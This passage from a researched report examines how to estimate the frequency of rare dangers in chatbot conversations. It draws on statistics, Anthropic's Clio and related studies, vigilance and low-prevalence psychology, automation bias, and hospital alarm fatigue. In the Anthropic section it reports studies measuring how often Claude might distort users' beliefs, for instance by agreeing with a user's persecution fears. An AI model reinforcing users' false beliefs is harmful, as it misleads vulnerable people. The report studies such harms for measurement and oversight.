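Large weights make the estimate sensitive to individual mistakes. In the stratified example, each reading from the low-risk group stands for 235,000 users, so wrongly flagging one adds 235,000 people to the estimated number in danger. Dobi and colleagues monitor this risk with the *effective sample size*, which is roughly the number of equally weighted readings that would give the same precision. The 10,000 stratified readings have an effective sample size of about 5,100. Pinterest also sends its most heavily weighted violations to experts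 when the measured rate jumps. This would also be a good use of a chatbot company's few clinicians.

### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

A language model can label far more conversations than people can, but its labels contain mistakes. *Prediction-powered inference* is a way to use them anyway. The model labels a large set of conversations, people read a small random part of the same traffic, and the difference between the two on that small part serves as a correction. For a prevalence, the formula that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) give in *Prediction-Powered Inference* amounts to

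estimate = AI rate in the large set − (AI rate in the small set − human rate in the small set)

Suppose the AI marks 0.30 percent of ten million conversations as dangerous. Human reviewers also read 50,000 of them. In that sample, the AI marks 0.29 percent and the reviewers mark 0.10 percent, so the AI overcounted by 0.19 percentage points. Subtracting that from 0.30 percent gives a corrected estimate of 0.11 percent. On average, this method gives the right answer however bad the AI is, as long as the reviewers are right.

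With plenty of AI labels, almost all the remaining uncertainty in the estimate comes from disagreement between the AI and the human reviewers. An AI that makes more mistakes than there are true cases therefore makes the estimate less precise than human review alone. The example detector, at 99 percent specificity, makes about 12.2 million mistakes a week, compared with 1.8 million true cases. Using its labels this way would make the margin of error 2.6 times as wide as ignoring them.

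*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains how to fix this. The statistician multiplies the AI labels by a weight, which is smaller when the labels are less reliable. The right weight guarantees a result at least as precise as human labels alone would give. For rare problems, the share of human readings this saves is at best about the AI's sensitivity times its precision. The example detector would save 0.90 × 0.12, or 11 percent. With 99.9 percent specificity, it would save 52 percent. So even a good detector would only cut the reading by about half, from 3.8 million messages to 1.8 million.

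Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) try to reduce human labeling further by choosing which items people label. In *Pro-Active Inference*, the computer picks the next item, favoring those the AI is least sure about, and the AI is updated as the labels come in. Across eight datasets, this usually beat an earlier method that had to accept or skip each item in a fixed order, but simpler methods sometimes did as well or better. With few labels, the first version of their formula could understate the uncertainty, so they added a correction. This kind of error is a risk when dangers are rare, because people could read 10,000 conversations, happen to find no dangerous one that the AI missed, and wrongly conclude that it misses nothing.

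The published savings in human labeling mostly come from easier problems. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes a new method that needed 616 human labels, compared with 742 for the best rival, to estimate the share of news headlines containing misinformation to within a range ten percentage points wide. That share was 55 percent. A range that wide would be useless for estimating the frequency of something found in 0.01 percent of messages.

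None of these methods corrects the reviewers' own errors. If reviewers wrongly flag 0.1 percent of harmless messages, the methods adjust the AI's labels to include the same mistake.

### How Anthropic measures with AI

Anthropic has published more than most companies about measuring intimate conversations with AI. Its main tool is Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A language model summarizes each conversation, leaving out private details. Software groups similar summaries into clusters, and a model writes a title and description for each cluster. Analysts look at the clusters instead of the conversations. A run on 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81. Human review of the same conversations would cost $500,000, at the $5 assumed earlier for each ten-minute review.

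People at Anthropic checked the summaries of 200 conversations, half random and half flagged as potentially harmful, and judged 96 percent accurate. The inaccurate summaries typically left out some of the user's requests in a long conversation on several topics. The reviewers also rated how concerning each conversation was on a scale of one to five, and their ranking closely matched the model's, with a correlation of 0.84 (1 is a perfect match). That is good evidence that the model can rank conversations by concern. The sample shows little about rare dangers, because 100 random conversations would usually contain none.

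Clio can help find the kinds of conversation that a detector gets wrong. Tamkin and colleagues compared Clio's concern scores with the flags from Anthropic's ordinary safety software, cluster by cluster. The safety software often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and it wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. This comparison takes much less work than reading conversations at random, but it treated Clio's scores as correct, so it would not reveal a danger that both systems miss. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't prove that something is absent and isn't useful for finding rare behavior, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

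Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) used AI to label about 4.5 million conversations and found that 2.9 percent were "affective", meaning that people sought advice, coaching, counseling, companionship or roleplay for emotional reasons. With a sample this large, the sampling error is only about 0.02 percentage points. The definition affects the figure far more. The University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice* reports that another Anthropic analysis, covering a million conversations, found that around 6 percent asked for personal advice, including advice about careers and money.

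To check Claude's labels, three people labeled 100 conversations that users had chosen to share, for example by submitting feedback. They agreed with Claude on the type of conversation 84.3 percent of the time, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025). Anthropic had already revised its definitions on public data until agreement passed 80 percent. The disagreement rate, almost 16 percent, is several times the 2.9 percent being measured. Some disagreements were probably about whether a chat was coaching or counseling, which would not change the total. But without separate figures for false positives and misses, outsiders can't correct the 2.9 percent for labeling errors.

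*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for more serious harm in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. It estimated how often Claude might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for instance by agreeing that the government was persecuting him. A small model discarded conversations that seemed irrelevant, and a larger one rated the remaining 110,233. The larger model found a severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076 percent of all 1.5 million conversations, or about 1,140. In about one conversation in 300, the user showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis.

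One person checked the ratings on 50 conversations, with seven ratings each. The larger model matched that person exactly 74 percent of the time and came within one level, on a four-level scale, 96 percent of the time. That seems good enough for spotting broad patterns, but it is a weak check on a rate as low as 0.076 percent. If the model wrongly rated one in 200 of the remaining conversations as severe, about 550 of the 1,140 severe ratings would be false. Even a check that found no mistakes in 50 conversations could not rule out an error rate of 6 percent.

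The first filter may also have discarded real cases. On 5,000 conversations from user feedback, it removed 12 percent of those the larger model rated moderate or severe. No person checked those ratings. The filter removed 78 percent of all the feedback conversations but 93 percent of the main sample, so the two sets clearly differed, and the 12 percent figure may not apply to the main sample.

Sharma and colleagues report that 0.048 percent of conversations showed users actually adopting distorted beliefs, with a 95 percent range of 0.045 to 0.052 percent. That range covers only sampling error, and they warn against reading their results as high-precision estimates. They tuned the classifier for this category on a handful of examples, and argue that if it were prone to false alarms, they would have seen many while searching for those examples. This makes a high false positive rate unlikely,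 but a rate of 0.02 percent would be hard to notice and would account for about two-fifths of the cases.

A somewhat larger human check would have taken little extra work. If the AI rated none of 600 harmless conversations "severe", the rule of three would rule out an error rate above one in 200, and one person could read all 600 in a little over three weeks. Getting permission to read conversations is harder. Sharma and colleagues viewed no user data without permission, so the people checking the AI's labels used conversations that users had submitted as feedback. These may not resemble the conversations users keep private.

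## Experiments on people who watch for rare events

The estimates so far assumed perfect reviewers or gave them an invented error rate. Since the 1940s, psychologists have measured how often people overlook rare things, mostly by asking them to watch dials, search X-rays of luggage or read mammograms. These tasks resemble a reviewer's job in that people go through hours of harmless material to find an occasional case that matters.

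### Attention over a long watch

During the Second World War, radar operators flew over the Bay of Biscay looking for the blips that marked German submarines. *Workload Transition*, a National Academies book, recounts that they missed more blips the longer they watched, although they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his clock test, published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a dial in regular steps and reported the occasional double step.

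Mackworth found that people detected fewer signals after the first half hour. Other laboratories soon saw the same decline, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces results from three early studies with about thirty signals an hour. In two of them, people detected around 70 percent of the signals at first and only slightly more than half at the end, after 80 minutes in one study and two hours in the other.

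In Mackworth's experiments, a half-hour rest or even a telephone call reduced or removed the decline, and so did telling people how they were doing. Urging them to pay attention had no effect. In a 1958 experiment by the psychologist Jenkins, thirty seconds of rest every five minutes made the decline much smaller.

Chat reviewers may not show the same decline. Mackworth's signals lasted only a moment, so anyone who looked away missed them. A worrying message stays on the screen until the reviewer closes the case. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not fall over a watch when signals stay visible. Reviewers may still get worse during a night shift for other reasons, such as lack of sleep, and hospital records are better evidence about that than a clock test.

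### Poorer discrimination or a stricter threshold

A person who misses more signals may have become worse at telling them from everything else, or may want more evidence before reporting one. In the early 1960s, psychologists began applying *signal detection theory*, which separates these two explanations, to vigilance.

The theory assumes that each case gives the reviewer an impression of some strength. Harmless cases give impressions that vary around an average of 0 in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. True cases vary in the same way around a higher average, called d′ (pronounced "d prime"). The reviewer says yes whenever the impression is stronger than a threshold t. Then

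share of true cases caught = Φ(d′ − t)

share of harmless cases wrongly marked = Φ(−t)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Psychologists call d′ "sensitivity", but here it will be called discrimination, because sensitivity already means the share of true cases caught.

Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 flags for suicidal planning, of which 120 are true cases, as in the earlier example with 99 percent specificity.

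| Reviewer | True cases caught | True cases missed | Harmless cases marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start (d′ = 2, t = 1) | 101 | 19 | 140 |
| Stricter threshold (d′ = 2, t = 1.5) | 83 | 37 | 59 |
| Poorer discrimination (d′ = 1.5, t = 1) | 83 | 37 | 140 |

The second and third reviewers miss the same number of people, but for different reasons. The second could catch more by marking doubtful cases, but would also raise more false alarms. If the third did the same, false alarms would rise well above 140, so that reviewer needs something else, such as more time or context.

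A strict threshold can be quite reasonable. If p is the share of true cases, the threshold that produces the fewest mistakes in total is

t = d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d′

With d′ = 2 and half of the cases true, the threshold that makes the reviewer right most often is 1, and the reviewer catches 84 percent of true cases. With 12 percent true, as in the table, that threshold rises to about 2, and the reviewer catches only half of the true cases. With 1 percent true, the reviewer catches one in ten. So a company that scores its reviewers on how often they are right would reward them for missing people in danger. To bring the threshold back to 1 in the 12 percent case, the company would have to count each miss as heavily as seven false alarms.

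Researchers still disagree about whether a long watch changes people's threshold for reporting a signal, their ability to discriminate signals from other events, or both. Almost all studies find a stricter threshold. A 1995 analysis also found poorer discrimination in most of 138 experimental conditions, especially in some tasks where events came quickly. But Thomson and colleagues argued in 2016 that much of this loss is an illusion. When people make almost no false alarms to begin with, false alarms can hardly fall further, so a stricter threshold shows up only as missed signals and looks like poorer discrimination. They had people watch a stream of words for four-legged animals, and included some animals without four legs to prompt false alarms. When they counted only the responses to those two kinds of animal, the threshold became stricter and discrimination stayed the same. Other researchers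 have disputed their methods.

Part of the stricter threshold may come from learning. People often start a watch expecting more signals than will come, and answer yes less often as they find out how rare the signals are. Craig's 1978 analysis of thirty studies supported this explanation. If it is right, a reviewer could become stricter without being tired.

### When the target is rare

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner tested whether rarity itself makes people miss what they are looking for. Volunteers looked for tools in images made to resemble X-rayed luggage, and each image stayed up until they answered. They missed about 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when 1 percent of the images did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the *low-prevalence effect*.

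Many laboratories have repeated the finding. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds for reporting one became stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average, a very large effect in psychology. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not change reliably. The direction of the shift is hardly in doubt, but its true size may be smaller than 1.8, because small studies reported the largest shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

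The relevant prevalence for a reviewer is the share of true cases in the queue, which is the precision of the flags. At 12 percent, the queue for suicidal planning would have a higher prevalence than most of the low-prevalence experiments, where typically 2 to 5 percent of images contained a target. Prevalence could be much lower in a queue for planned violence. In the earlier example, reviewers opened about 900 conversations for each real threat, a prevalence of 0.1 percent.

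In a phone game about luggage screening, players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted those 30 kinds only 27 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time. Rarity may not explain the whole gap, since some of the rare items may also have been harder to recognize. A game also gives players little reason to be thorough. Even so, a reviewer who sees suicidal messages every day and a planned shooting once a year could well be much better at recognizing the suicidal messages.

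People who read random samples to measure how common a problem is may see true cases even less often, and the cases they miss would make the problem look rarer than it is.

### Trained professionals

Laboratory volunteers have no training and nothing at stake, so *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested radiologists at a large hospital during their normal work. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 mammograms into the screening queue, 50 with cancer and 50 without. This raised the share of cancers in the queue from about 0.3 percent to about 1 percent. None of the fourteen radiologists reported noticing a planted case. Six of them later read all 100 images in a laboratory session of around three hours, knowing it was a test.

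| | Normal work (about 1% cancers) | Laboratory (50% cancers) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy women marked for follow-up | 20% | 27% |

Of the fifteen cancers missed during normal work, seven were found by all six laboratory readers, and each of the other eight was found by at least one. So the signs of cancer were usually visible to someone in the same practice.

In signal detection theory, these percentages imply a stricter threshold during normal work and poorer discrimination, with d′ falling from about 1.8 to 1.4. If only the threshold had changed, false positives should have dropped from 27 percent to about 10, but they dropped only to 20. The apparent drop in discrimination could be chance, as fifty healthy images are too few to settle it. It could also be a real effect of working conditions, because the two settings differed in more than prevalence. Evans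 and colleagues acknowledge these other differences but argue that motivation should have been higher with apparently real patients, which would make the 30 percent miss rate harder to explain away.

Experience does not seem to protect people much from shifting thresholds. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference in how far professionals' and novices' thresholds moved. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* cites similar results for specialists who read cervical cancer tests and for newly trained airport screeners. Chat reviewers with a clinical background might know better what a suicidal plan looks like, but there is no reason to expect that knowledge to keep their thresholds steady.

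### Does feedback help?

Mackworth's watchers did better when they learned how they were doing, but in searches for rare targets, feedback has tended to make people do worse. Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every image whether they were right made the shift toward a strict threshold about one standard deviation larger. This is probably because almost all the feedback confirms a correct "no", so people learn to expect another.

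Without feedback, people may instead begin to see the target where it isn't. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) asked people to judge 240 research proposals as if they sat on an ethics board. After 96 proposals, the unethical ones became rarer for some participants, who then began to reject ambiguous proposals they would have approved earlier. In a simpler version with blue and purple dots, people's judgments shifted in the same way even when Levari and colleagues told them to stay consistent and offered them money for it.

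The psychologist Patrick Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found both effects in one kind of task. People searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in either 80 or 20 percent of displays. When Ts were rare, the 106 people who got feedback missed more of them, while the 98 who got none missed no more than before but raised more false alarms. In some tests on road hazards and cancer cells, however, removing feedback didn't reverse the effect and only kept people's threshold for reporting a target where it was.

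This makes it hard to predict how chat reviewers would err. They seldom learn what happened to someone whose flag they dismissed, so they are more like Levari's ethics board. If the software began flagging milder conversations, they might start to treat ordinary sadness as a crisis and alert parents unnecessarily. But if a supervisor checks only the cases that reviewers pass on, the supervisor will correct false alarms and never see missed crises, which would plausibly make reviewers pass on fewer cases. A company could find out which way its reviewers' judgments are shifting by giving them the same set of old conversations every few months.

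### Bursts, planted cases and second readers

Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that the only one that improved detection of rare targets was adding short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback. In that experiment, people searched 1,000 bags, 2 percent of which contained a target, interrupted by ten bursts of 40 bags, half of which contained a target. They no longer missed rare targets more often than common ones, but they raised more false alarms, so they had not become better at telling bags with targets from bags without them.

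Bursts may work on professionals too. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a test in which airport screeners looked at five sets of bags. Weapons were rare in every set except the fourth. The screeners did better in that set, and the improvement lasted into the fifth. Practice could account for some of the improvement, because the set with more weapons came late. At 400 extra bags per 1,000, the same scheme would also add about 30,000 people to the team of 75,600 that would read every flag for suicidal planning.

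The effect of a burst also wears off within a few dozen cases, so Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, mixed known targets into the work throughout. They compared this with the practice of a breast screening service in Victoria, Australia, where two people read each image and a third settles disagreements. In their version, only one person read each image at first, and they used the time saved to add planted targets, which raised prevalence from 4 to 44 percent. Volunteers caught more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and the study found no convincing improvement in their ability to tell targets from clear images. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Planting targets also slowed the reading of real cases. In the first of the two experiments, people took 23 seconds to decide that an image was clear, up from 13.5.

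Another weakness of planted cases is that practice with one kind of target may not help people find others. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had people look for two rare letters, T and O, and varied how often each appeared among the planted cases. People got better mainly at finding the letter that was planted more often. Eye tracking suggested that they were looking for that letter's features and had not loosened their threshold, which differs from what Chen and Howe found. If conversations work the same way, planting obvious suicide notes would do little to help reviewers recognize a manic user who is about to give away his savings.

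Chen and Howe report from earlier work that two people looking for rare targets tend to miss the same ones, so a second reader is a weaker safeguard than it seems.

Appeals to conscience have not done much better. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, asked people to sign a pledge. The pledge reduced misses in a letter search but not in a search for cancers in mammograms. Falsely telling people that they had missed cancers did reduce misses, but it also increased false alarms, and a company would struggle to keep deceiving its reviewers.

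### Working with an AI's opinion

In all of these experiments, people worked without a machine's advice. But chat reviewers open a conversation because software has already flagged it, and they may also see a risk score or a summary. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's output without enough checking. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, distinguished between following wrong advice and overlooking a problem because the machine did not flag it. Experts and beginners made both kinds of mistake, and training or instructions did not reliably prevent them.

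Dratsch and colleagues tested the first kind in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). Radiologists rated mammograms using suggestions they believed came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience gave far fewer correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong. The most experienced were misled least, but even their accuracy dropped steeply. The experiment shows that a wrong suggestion can lead trained people to misjudge what they would otherwise have judged correctly. It doesn't show how often this would happen with a good system, because wrong suggestions were more frequent than they would be in practice.

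*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found that a person and an AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The shortfall was largest when they had to choose between options, which is what a reviewer does, and they did better when they had to create something. Pairs also tended to beat the person alone when the person was better than the AI at the task, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

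Signal detection theory shows how a pair can do worse than one of its members. If a person and an AI make independent mistakes, the best possible combination of their impressions has a discrimination of

d′ of the pair = √(d′ of the person² + d′ of the AI²)

which is always higher than either alone. To reach it, the person must give each opinion the right weight. Suppose the AI has a d′ of 2 and a tired reviewer has 0.5. The ideal pair reaches 2.06, a very small improvement. If the reviewer gives both opinions equal weight, the pair reaches only 1.77, so the AI would have done better alone. The reviewer has to know when to defer, and in chat review there is little feedback to learn that from.

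The average in the meta-analysis covers many tasks in which somebody could score the answers. A company can't tell whether a reviewer or an AI is better at recognizing real danger in a chat without outcomes to score them against, so these results alone don't justify taking people out of the process.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial with 105,934 women. Normally, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, according to Lund University, software gave each image a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious spots.

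Radiologists in the AI group had 44 percent less reading to do and found 29 percent more cancers, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). Finding more cancers does not necessarily mean missing fewer, so researchers followed the women and counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between two screenings or within two years after the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

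| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95 percent range of 0.65 to 1.18. Gommers and colleagues had set out to show that the rate with AI was at most 20 percent higher, and the trial met that standard because the top of the range is below 1.20. But the range includes 1, so the trial did not prove that AI reduces interval cancers.

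The rise in sensitivity is also probably due partly to how true cases were counted. The published rates imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, a difference of about 80, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers with AI (82 versus 93). Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have come to light during the follow-up without AI. Some may have been dangerous cancers caught early, and others may have grown too slowly to do harm. Both kinds raise the measured sensitivity, because they count as true cases only in the group where they were found. A chatbot company could produce the same effect by alerting more families and counting every worried family as a true case.

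Still, the radiologists did at least as well with much less reading, and their unchanged specificity means they did not do so simply by marking more women. MASAI is consistent with the meta-analysis because a team can do better than people alone and still do worse than the AI alone. Gommers and colleagues compared AI-supported radiologists with radiologists working without AI, whereas Vaccaro and colleagues compared human-AI pairs with whichever did better alone, which was sometimes the AI.

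MASAI also had a protection that chat review lacks. A radiologist looked at every mammogram, including those with the lowest scores, so a mammogram that the software wrongly scored low still had one reader, though not a second. When a chatbot company's software fails to flag a conversation, normally nobody reads it.

### From images to conversations

A tumor is somewhere in the image, where another radiologist can point to it, but the danger in a conversation may lie in the order of events, as with the man who asked about the car park. The experiments with text are closer to reviewing conversations, but Levari's participants judged separate proposals and Thomson's judged single words, so neither group had to connect details many pages apart.

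The threshold for saying yes is therefore probably only part of the problem. Wolfe and Van Wert's account of visual search includes a second threshold, for when to stop looking. In Cox's experiment with feedback, people gave up sooner on displays without a target when targets were rare. A long conversation gives reviewers many more chances to stop early than a single display does. A reviewer who stops after ten minutes has read only about a third of what an average user sends in a week. If that third is harmless, the reviewer may dismiss the flag without having misjudged anything they read.

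An AI summary that points to the worrying passages could reduce early stopping, but could also worsen it if reviewers read only those passages. Some of Clio's summaries leave things out, and automation bias makes people overlook that kind of mistake. When software marks a spot on a mammogram, the rest of the breast is still visible at a glance, but a reviewer has to scroll to see the rest of a conversation.

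Companies could measure these errors with the method Evans and colleagues used and suggested as a routine quality check. If a company inserted fifty dangerous conversations into the normal queue and reviewers missed 30 percent, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way. With 323 conversations, it would fall to five points, and reviewing them at ten minutes each would take only 54 hours. Finding the conversations would be harder, because Evans and colleagues had biopsies to confirm their cancers, while a company would need chats from people who later acted on what they wrote, or invented chats realistic enough that reviewers couldn't recognize them as tests.

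## Alarm and alert fatigue in hospitals

Bedside monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heartbeat or breathing looks wrong, and prescribing software shows a warning when a doctor orders a drug that might do harm. Most of these alerts need no action. Staff who get many of them may respond more slowly or less often, which is called *alert fatigue*, or *alarm fatigue* for monitors. Laboratory experiments on attention last hours, but researchers in hospitals have recorded the behavior of nurses and doctors who have worked with these alerts for years.

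### Alarms at the bedside

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from five San Francisco intensive care units with a total of 77 beds. In 31 days, the monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 were audible, which is 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

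Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and found that 88.8 percent were false. That is a precision of about 11 percent, close to the 12 percent calculated earlier for flags about suicidal planning. Some false alarms came from patients moving, for example while brushing their teeth. The share of false alarms varied widely by type. It was 32 percent for ventricular fibrillation and 97 percent for a slow rhythm called ventricular bradycardia. One patient with weak heart signals produced 45 percent of the alarms checked, so the results might have been quite different in another month.

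Even a correct alarm may not call for treatment. Under guidelines, ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm, needs drug treatment in hospital only if it lasts at least 30 seconds. Drew and colleagues counted 168 true alarms for this rhythm, after excluding one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode. Of these, 12 were for episodes that lasted at least 30 seconds, and all 12 were life-threatening. The monitors had sounded 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, so about one in 300 was for such an emergency.

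Drew and colleagues also recount a 2010 death in which the monitor sounded several alarms for a low heart rate before the patient's heart stopped. Nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

### What nurses did on film

Researchers at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia filmed nurses to see how quickly they responded to alarms, in a pilot that covered 210 hours and 5,070 alarms. MacMurchy, Stemler and colleagues (2017) report in *Acceptability, Feasibility, and Cost of Using Video to Evaluate Alarm Fatigue* that nurses responded more slowly when there had been more non-actionable alarms (those that required no action) in the previous two hours.

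A larger study by the same group did not find this. Bonafide, Localio and Holmes (2017), in *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms*, filmed 38 nurses and 100 children for 551 hours. Only 50 of 11,745 alarms were actionable. Recent non-actionable alarms made no difference to response time (Healio, *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition*, 2017), but several other factors did. The table gives adjusted median response times when the nurse was outside the room.

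| Faster | Minutes | Slower | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 | Any other alarm | 10.4 |
| Nurse has one patient | 3.5 | Nurse has more than two | 10.6 |
| Nurse has under a year's experience | 4.4 | A year or more | 8.8 |
| Earlier alarms needed action | 5.5 | Earlier alarms did not | 10.7 |
| No family in the room | 6.3 | Family in the room | 11.7 |

Nurses reached actionable alarms in under a minute on average, according to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* The hospital's researchers took this as a sign that nurses were very good at predicting which alarms mattered, which is probably partly right. However, an alarm could count as actionable because a clinician was seen acting on it, and a nurse who arrives quickly will find more to act on, since many problems pass by themselves. There were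 also only 50 actionable alarms.

Nurses can make these predictions because they have information that the monitor lacks. In *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019), observers followed nine nurses. When the nurses heard an alarm while outside the child's room, 67 percent of the time they decided not to respond and did not check further, usually because something about the situation reassured them, such as a medical team already being with the child. The observers recorded 207 responses, 14 of which led to a clinical intervention.

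Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017), in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, filmed the rooms of ten newborns in a Dutch intensive care unit. When no nurse was in the room, one arrived within 90 seconds for 26 percent of critical alarms. But half of the low-oxygen alarms, the most common kind, ended within ten seconds, and nurses were more likely to come if an alarm continued. A low response rate is therefore weak evidence of fatigue unless researchers also know how many of the ignored alarms mattered.

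### Warnings on the screen

Doctors dismiss, or *override*, most of the warnings that prescribing software shows them. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46 and 96 percent of alerts. Experts who checked the overrides judged 29 to 100 percent of them appropriate, depending on the study. For warnings that two drugs might interact, the range was 0 to 95 percent. Because these results vary so much, a hospital can't judge from its override rate alone whether its doctors are being careless or sensible.

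*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) found that doctors and other prescribers at a hospital in Alabama overrode 98.9 percent of 101,492 drug allergy alerts in 2023. Most of these overrides seem to have been right, because in 70 percent of cases the patient had been given the same drug before. But prescribers also overrode 98.5 percent of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions, so the recorded severity had almost no effect on their decisions. The paper cites earlier research linking inappropriate overrides to a sixfold increase in the risk of harm from a drug.

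The software asked for a reason each time. The most common answer was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", but physicians told Masud and colleagues informally that they often anticipate the alert and pick a meaningless reason. A chat company that makes reviewers choose a reason for dismissing a flag could collect equally useless records.

Doctors do respond to some alerts. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* found that they accepted 40 percent of drug interaction alerts in primary care practices linked to two Harvard hospitals, where many unimportant warnings had been screened out. But among the prescribers who overrode alerts most often, about a third of the overrides checked were inappropriate. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* describes a much rarer alert, for patients whose genes affect how they break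 down certain painkillers. Prescribers accepted 63 percent of 2,361 such alerts, and the rate stayed between 60 and 66 percent from 2020 to 2024.

### When more reminders mean fewer accepted

The best data on the number of alerts come from *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017), which studied how 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York responded to 1.27 million reminders about things like vaccines and cancer screening. With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept any given one.

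If that relationship is causal and holds at every number of reminders, adding reminders eventually lowers the total that clinicians accept. Suppose they accept 40 percent when they get one reminder per visit. With n reminders,

reminders accepted per visit = n × 0.40 × 0.7^(n − 1)

| Reminders per visit | Share accepted | Accepted per 100 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40 |
| 2 | 28% | 56 |
| 3 | 20% | 59 |
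| 4 | 14% | 55 |
| 6 | 7% | 40 |
| 8 | 3% | 26 |

Clinicians accept the most reminders in total when they get three per visit, and with six they accept no more than they would with one. The median clinician in the study received 3.2 reminders per visit and accepted about 19 percent of them, so the 40 percent starting point is realistic.

The causal claim is less certain because Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians with one another and did not run an experiment. A clinician who ignores a reminder will probably see it again at the next visit, so ignoring reminders could itself raise the number per visit. The researchers adjusted for the share of repeated reminders, but this may not remove all of the effect. The true drop per reminder could well be smaller than 30 percent, in which case the peak would come later.

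### Overload or learned distrust

Alert fatigue has two main explanations. One is *overload*, in which people get more alerts than they have the time or attention to sort. The other is *learned distrust*, in which people find that an alert is seldom right and stop taking it seriously. A chat company could reduce overload by hiring more reviewers, but those reviewers would still have no reason to trust a flag that is usually wrong.

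Several findings are consistent with overload as a cause of alert fatigue. Clinicians accepted fewer reminders when more came at once, and nurses in Philadelphia were slower to respond to alarms when they had more patients and as their shifts went on. Ancker and colleagues also cite a trial of public health messages in which each extra message per week cut people's odds of remembering the content by 41 percent. But in their own data, clinicians who saw more patients did not accept fewer reminders, and an influential earlier review they cite found no link across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden.

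Learned distrust better explains why the same people treat alerts differently. Philadelphia's nurses responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in about a minute but left others for ten. They also responded faster when a child's earlier alarms had been worth answering. Nurses in their first year responded twice as fast as the rest, perhaps because they had not yet learned how often alarms are false, although new nurses may also be more cautious. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one hospital worker said of the record system's poor alerts, "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved".

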